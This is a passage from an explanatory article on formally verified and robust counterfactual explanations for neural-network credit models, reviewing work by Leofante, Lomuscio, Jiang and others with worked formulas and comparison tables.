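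VeriX scored better on robustness. Wang and colleagues computed the score by replacing the features outside the explanation with features from images of class t and counting how often the prediction did not change to t. They call this robustness against noisy execution, but replacing most of an image is very different from the small errors that Leofante and Lomuscio had in mind.

Scores for sets of features don't apply to Leofante and Lomuscio's method, which alters whole inputs, so Wang and colleagues compared it with ViTaX only qualitatively, in a figure. They still list it among the methods that ViTaX "significantly outperforms", but their measurements don't support that part of the claim.

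### Larger networks

The speed of complete verification depends on the size of the box as well as the size of the network. In a small box, most ReLU units are either always on or always off, so the verifier doesn't need to split them into cases. In a larger box, more units can be either on or off depending on the input, so a query can be hard even on a fairly small network.

Explanations like VeriX's are especially demanding to compute because a verifier has to check, one feature at a time, whether each belongs in the explanation. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, Alessandro De Palma, Greta Dolcetti and Caterina Urban put the practical limit for optimal explanations, which contain no superfluous features, at networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. They also tried the standard definition on image classifiers with about 230,000 ReLUs, allowing 60 seconds per query. After several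 hours per image, the verifier had found no counterexamples, which are needed to show that a feature belongs in the explanation.

Their algorithm, FaVeX, first tests features in batches. It switches to testing them one at a time once a batch has shrunk to a single feature that the verifier still can't prove irrelevant. Each query differs only slightly from the one before, so FaVeX reuses the previous query's division into cases. It also starts its search for a counterexample from the previous near miss and varies only the newly added feature.

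These savings were not enough for the largest networks, so De Palma and colleagues also weakened the definition of an explanation. They label a feature "unknown" if the verifier times out on it, and they let unknown features vary in all later queries. This enlarges the region and makes counterexamples easier to find. In an example with nine features, the standard procedure returns features 6, 7 and 9, but it finds a counterexample only for 6 and times out on the other two. The new procedure returns 6, 8 and 9 with counterexamples and marks 7 as unknown. This list is longer, but it shows which features the verifier found to be decisive.

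With both changes, FaVeX found counterexamples on networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs. The proof that the features outside the explanation can vary together without changing the class still holds, but De Palma and colleagues gave up the assurance that every feature inside it is necessary. Their large networks came from research on certified training, which makes a network's robustness easier for verifiers to prove, so an ordinary network of the same size could be harder to verify.

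Leofante and Lomuscio's method needs only about ten queries to measure a radius, but each query lets all the features vary. Counting a timeout as a failure would be the equivalent compromise, and Wang and colleagues' tests suggest that the loss can be small. On a small network for handwritten digits, an approximate solver cut ViTaX's average time from 31 seconds to 2 and the number of features it could certify from 130 to 111. Credit scoring needs such compromises less than image recognition does, since a HELOC application has only 23 features and a fairly small network can process it.

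## Explanations that survive a changed model

Leofante and Lomuscio's certificate holds for one network with fixed parameters. If the bank retrains the network while an applicant is still paying off debts, the certificate no longer applies. Since 2023, Leofante has written papers on this problem with other co-authors, most often Junqi Jiang, Antonio Rago and Francesca Toni. Lomuscio did not co-write any of these papers, but the project page for Leofante's fellowship lists them alongside the two that Leofante and Lomuscio wrote together.

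Toni and Rago work on explainable AI at Imperial, particularly computational argumentation, which represents conflicting information as arguments that attack or support one another. One of the joint papers applies argumentation to networks whose outputs conflict. The others mostly use the same verification tools as the work with Lomuscio.

### Intervals in place of weights

Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2023), in *Formalising the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks*, introduced a property called Δ-robustness. Let θ be the list of a network's parameters and ρ the largest change that any one of them may undergo. The set Δ then contains every network with the same architecture whose parameters θ′ stay within that bound. A counterfactual explanation x is Δ-robust if all of these networks approve it:

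$$M_{\theta'}(x) = 1 \quad \text{for all } \theta' \text{ with } \lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert_\infty \le \rho.$$

The condition resembles robustness to noisy execution, except that the box now surrounds the network's parameters and the explanation stays fixed.

Since Δ contains infinitely many networks, Jiang and colleagues replace each parameter by an interval and compute the range of scores that the explanation can receive. Take the linear score s(x) = x₁ − x₂, with approval at 0 or above, and let ρ = 0.05. The first weight can be anything from 0.95 to 1.05, the second anything from −1.05 to −0.95, and the constant term anything from −0.05 to 0.05. The lowest possible score for the explanation (0.2, 0.1) is

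$$0.95 \times 0.2 - 1.05 \times 0.1 - 0.05 = 0.035,$$

so every model in the family approves it. For (0.9, 0.8), the same calculation gives −0.035, and at least one model refuses.

In a deeper network, bounding each unit separately can make the range too wide, because it ignores the fact that a unit sends the same value to every unit it feeds. *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024), the journal version, gives a MILP encoding that accounts for this. Each unit has one variable for its value v and another for whether it is on or off. The product of an uncertain weight and an uncertain v isn't linear, but a ReLU unit's value is never negative, so the product must lie between (w − ρ)v and (w + ρ)v, which are both linear in v. The solver then looks for the lowest final score any permitted network could give, and the explanation is Δ-robust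 if that score is at least 0.

A changed network might also approve the original application, in which case the applicant's effort was unnecessary. Jiang and colleagues therefore call an explanation strictly Δ-robust only if every network in Δ also refuses the original input. They treat this condition as optional, since many uses don't need it.

### Why protection against noise is not enough

The linear case shows how tolerance to noise differs from tolerance to model changes. For a score s(x) = w·x + b, an execution error of up to δ in every feature can lower the score by at most δ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. A change of up to ρ in every parameter can lower it by at most ρ(‖x‖₁ + 1), where the 1 comes from the constant term. The two conditions for robustness are therefore

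$$s(x) \ge \delta \lVert w \rVert_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad s(x) \ge \rho\,(\lVert x \rVert_1 + 1).$$

The points (0.2, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.8) both score 0.1 under s(x) = x₁ − x₂, and both tolerate noise of 0.05. But the first tolerates parameter changes of about 0.077 and the second only about 0.037, a difference that a certificate for noise doesn't capture. Maragno and co-authors had pointed out that these two kinds of robustness are independent.

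The tolerance to parameter changes also depends on how the bank encodes its data. Suppose the bank shifts the origin of the two features to (0.9, 0.8) and adjusts the constant term so that every applicant keeps the same score. The second explanation is now at the origin and tolerates parameter changes of 0.1, while the first tolerates only about 0.042. This reverses their order, even though the model's decisions are unchanged. The noise tolerance is still 0.05 for both.

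### Choosing ρ and paying for it

Jiang and colleagues suggest two ways to choose ρ. A bank that updates its network in small steps can measure how far the parameters usually move. The experiments did this by updating each network with 10% of the data held back for retraining. Retraining from scratch may move the parameters arbitrarily far, so a bank that does this can instead raise ρ until all the explanations for a validation set stay valid under several retrained networks. The second method gave much smaller values, about as large as the parameter changes from an update with 2% of the new data.

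With the second procedure, ρ no longer estimates how far the parameters will move. The proof still covers every network within ρ, but the retrained network may well be outside that set, so the evidence that the explanation will survive comes from the validation test.

The 2023 paper found significant deficiencies in every existing method it examined. The journal version tested eleven methods on four datasets, using networks with two hidden layers of 6 to 20 units. For methods not designed for robustness, the share of Δ-robust explanations soon fell to zero as ρ grew. Some methods designed for robustness also failed at larger values of ρ. One of these, ST-CE, favours training examples that the network classifies confidently. On the consumer-credit dataset Give Me Some Credit, 92% of its explanations were Δ-robust at ρ = 0.02, but only 6% were at ρ = 0.091.

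The results for HELOC, the home-equity dataset that Leofante and Lomuscio also used, show the drawbacks of this protection. MCE uses MILP to find the closest valid explanation, and MCE-R repeats that search at increasing distances until an explanation passes the Δ-robustness test. RNCE searches the training data for the nearest example that passes. ROAR is an earlier gradient-based method that Sohini Upadhyay and colleagues designed for bounded parameter changes.

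| Method | Valid after retraining | Δ-robust at smaller ρ | Δ-robust at larger ρ | Distance | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCE | 22% | 0% | 0% | 0.014 | 1.40 |
| ST-CE | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0.078 | 1.04 |
| ROAR | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.454 | 6.94 |
| MCE-R, smaller ρ | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.031 | 1.94 |
| MCE-R, larger ρ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.049 | 3.04 |
| RNCE, smaller ρ | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.083 | 1.04 |
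| RNCE, larger ρ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.150 | 1.13 |

An outlier score near 1 means the explanation resembles real applicants. Adding the test at the smaller ρ raised MCE's survival rate from 22% to 100% and roughly doubled the distance. The larger ρ did not improve survival further on the 15 retrained networks, and it made the advice more demanding and less realistic. ST-CE's explanations all survived retraining even though none passed the test at the larger ρ, so failing it is weak evidence that retraining will break an explanation.

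Larger bounds also take longer to check. RNCE took about 33 seconds for 20 HELOC applicants at the smaller ρ and 671 seconds at the larger one.

MCE-R finds close explanations that may be unrealistic, while RNCE finds realistic ones that are further away. Jiang, Lan, Leofante, Rago and Toni had already tried to combine the two aims in 2023, in *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation*. Their method, PROPLACE, first uses the nearest training examples that pass the Δ-robustness test to define a realistic search region. It then works like Maragno and colleagues' method for noise, except that its growing list contains networks from Δ on which a candidate explanation fails, instead of small changes to the candidate that make it fail.

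Jiang and colleagues proved that the procedure converges. They compared it with six other methods on four datasets, and it produced the most robust and most plausible explanations. Its explanations also required smaller changes than those from the most robust competing method.

### Several networks at once

Model multiplicity needs a different approach, because equally accurate networks can have very different parameters. For *Counterfactual Explanations and Model Multiplicity* (2023), Leofante, Botoeva and Rajani trained up to five networks to the same accuracy on German credit data, changing only the random seed. They generated 50 explanations for each network and tested them on the others. With two networks, half of the explanations from a method by Arnaud Van Looveren and Janis Klaise were valid for both. With five networks, under 20% were valid for all five. The corresponding figures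 for Wachter's method were 98% and 79%.

To find explanations that hold for every network, Elena Botoeva and Vineet Rajani, both at the University of Kent, and Leofante join the networks into one. This product network gives all of them the same input and adds a few layers that compare their answers. For network j, let gⱼ be the score for the original class minus the score for the new one. The added layers compute

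$$y_j = \max(0,\, 1 - \max(0, g_j)), \qquad v = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} y_j.$$

A network that scores the new class higher than the original has a negative gⱼ, so yⱼ is 1. A network that still scores the original class higher has a positive gⱼ, so yⱼ is below 1. The output v is therefore 0 only if no network scores the original class higher. For example, if two networks have g₁ = −0.3 and g₂ = 0.2, then y₁ = 1, y₂ = 0.8 and v = 0.1, so the explanation fails. A tie would also give yⱼ = 1, so to rule out ties the product network also outputs |gⱼ| for each network, which must be above zero.

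An ordinary verifier can then search for an input within a given distance that meets these conditions. The product network grows only in proportion to the size of the networks inside it. Leofante and colleagues used this to prove that deciding whether a common explanation exists is NP-complete, the same complexity class as for a single network. They extended the result to networks with different architectures.

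Using a MILP version of the construction, they found a common explanation for every input they tried. On a diabetes dataset, the average distance rose from 0.90 for two networks to 1.09 for five. On the credit data, finding an explanation for 50 networks took about 12 seconds, though these networks had only two hidden layers of ten units. All the networks also had to agree on the original input, which reduced the number of usable inputs on an air-pollution dataset from 41 for two networks to 22 for five. Some disagreement was to be expected there, because the networks were only 52% accurate on a two-class task.

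The networks in a product can differ by any amount, unlike those in Δ, but they must already exist. A bank can use the method to protect an applicant whichever of its current networks it chooses, but it can't include networks it hasn't trained yet.

If the networks disagree about the applicant, the bank has to settle on a decision as well as an explanation. Jiang, Rago, Leofante and Toni (2023), in *Recourse under Model Multiplicity via Argumentative Ensembling (Technical Report)*, apply computational argumentation to this case. Each network and each explanation becomes an argument. Two networks attack each other if their decisions differ, and so do an explanation and any network it fails on. Each network and its own explanation support each other. The bank can also rank networks, for instance by accuracy, which removes attacks by lower-ranked networks on higher-ranked ones. The method then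 selects the largest group of arguments that is free of internal conflict and can defend itself.

Argumentative ensembling can overturn a majority vote. The extended version of *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity* (Jiang, Rago and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three networks reject an application and two accept it. The three rejecting networks' explanations fail on one another, so the method selects the other two networks and the applicant is accepted. The bank gets an explanation that holds for both selected networks, but its decision goes against most of its networks.

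### When retraining exceeds the bound

A Δ-robustness proof covers only networks within Δ, and retraining often produces a network outside it. In *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024) took the values of ρ from the first Δ-robustness paper and retrained a network on each of four datasets with additional data. The largest parameter change exceeded ρ every time, and on the credit dataset it was more than 25 times ρ. Yet all 50 explanations that MILP had certified for each dataset remained valid.

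Luca Marzari, Ferdinando Cicalese and Alessandro Farinelli of the University of Verona, with Leofante, also proved that deciding whether Δ contains a network that rejects a given explanation is NP-complete. They concluded that exact checking would not scale and proposed sampling networks from Δ instead.

Their algorithm, APΔS, draws n networks at random and accepts the explanation only if all of them approve it. If less than a fraction R of the networks in Δ approved the explanation, the chance that all n samples would do so is below Rⁿ. To be confident at level α that at least a fraction R approve, one needs

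$$1 - R^n \ge \alpha.$$

With R = 0.995 and α = 0.999, n is about 1,378. A successful test then gives 99.9% confidence that at most 0.5% of the networks in Δ would refuse. APΔS only runs each network, so it avoids the MILP encoding. It can also search for the largest ρ at which the test succeeds.

Sampling produced less demanding advice than exact certification in all four cases:

| Dataset | ρ in the exact method | Largest change in retraining | Distance, exact | Distance, sampled |
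|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.212 | 0.077 |
| Air pollution | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.059 | 0.042 |
| Small-business loans | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| Credit | 0.05 | 1.28 | 0.031 | 0.028 |

All the sampled explanations survived retraining on three of the datasets, but on the credit data only 94% did.

Suppose that a linear model scores an applicant who has 20 features, each equal to 0.5. If every parameter changes by ρ in the most harmful direction, the score falls by 11ρ. Independent random changes mostly cancel out, and 99.5% of the time they lower the score by less than about 3.6ρ. The sampled test therefore accepts explanations much closer to the decision boundary. But retraining moves many parameters together to fit new data rather than drawing them at random from Δ, so the resulting network could be among the 0.5% that reject the applicant.

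APΔS also errs on the unsafe side when it searches for the largest ρ. Marzari and colleagues show that, within the precision of the search, it never returns a ρ below the true worst-case limit. It may return a higher one, at which some permitted network refuses.

Because APΔS needs no special encoding, it also works for other architectures. *Probabilistically Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (Marzari, Leofante and colleagues, 2025) uses it to certify explanations for transformers that classify tabular data and are much larger than the networks in earlier work on robust counterfactual explanations. The paper also extends the hardness result to "naturally occurring" changes, an alternative definition that lets parameters move arbitrarily far as long as the network's predictions stay the same on average and vary little on realistic inputs. A guarantee for one kind of change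 doesn't carry over to the other.

### Tests on other kinds of change

Leofante and Matthew Wicker published a short book, *Robust Explainable AI*, in 2025. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (Duell and Fan, 2026) looks for explanations for which the model's prediction has high confidence and low variance, and gives a probabilistic guarantee that they are robust to model changes. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses agreement among sampled models to identify where explanations are likely to remain valid.

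The most useful evidence about the Imperial methods is an independent comparison, *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026). It tested eight methods on four datasets under eight kinds of change, including new random seeds, resampled training data, different architectures and small parameter changes. Kostrzewa and Zięba built 25 changed networks of each kind for every original network and used none of them to generate explanations.

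Small random parameter changes, the kind closest to Δ, altered under 1% of the networks' predictions on average, while retraining on resampled data altered 4.9%. Between 94% and 100% of APΔS's explanations survived the small parameter changes. On a breast-cancer dataset, however, only 11% survived a new random seed and 16% a new architecture.

Raising ρ to cover a new seed wouldn't have helped. Two networks can make the same predictions with very different parameters, since swapping two hidden units reorders the parameters without changing the output. When Kostrzewa and Zięba estimated ρ from independently initialised networks, they got values between 0.62 and 0.96. APΔS then found no explanation for any of the 30 requests they tried.

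They also retested each explanation that APΔS had chosen on a fresh sample of networks. On a wine-quality dataset, APΔS returned an explanation for 99.8% of requests, but only 78% of requests led to one that passed the second test. If an explanation fails that test, the bank can't reissue the certificate, though the failure doesn't prove that the explanation fails on more than 0.5% of networks. A search that tries many candidates will sometimes accept one because of a lucky sample.

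RNCE held up much better, with 97.9% to 99.2% of its explanations surviving, depending on the dataset, although Kostrzewa and Zięba certified them only for parameter changes of up to 0.005. They attribute the survival rate to their retraining procedures and not to the certificate, which doesn't cover the changes that retraining made. Some of the robustness comes from using real training examples, since a nearest-neighbour method with no robustness test reached 82% to 95%. Adding the Δ-robustness test raised survival by 4 to 17 percentage points and increased the distance by 1% to 19%, so the test was useful even for networks well outside the range it covers.

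The most reliable method was RobX, which Sanghamitra Dutta and colleagues had published in 2022. At least 99.4% of its explanations survived under every kind of change. RobX adds small random noise to a candidate explanation, without varying the network's parameters, and checks that the current network's score for the desired class is high and stable. If it isn't, RobX moves the candidate towards a suitable training example. Noise and model changes are independent threats in theory, but in practice testing with noisy inputs was a good guide to whether an explanation would survive retraining. On HELOC, RobX's less strict setting required about as much change as RNCE, while the stricter one required over 40% more and was no more robust.
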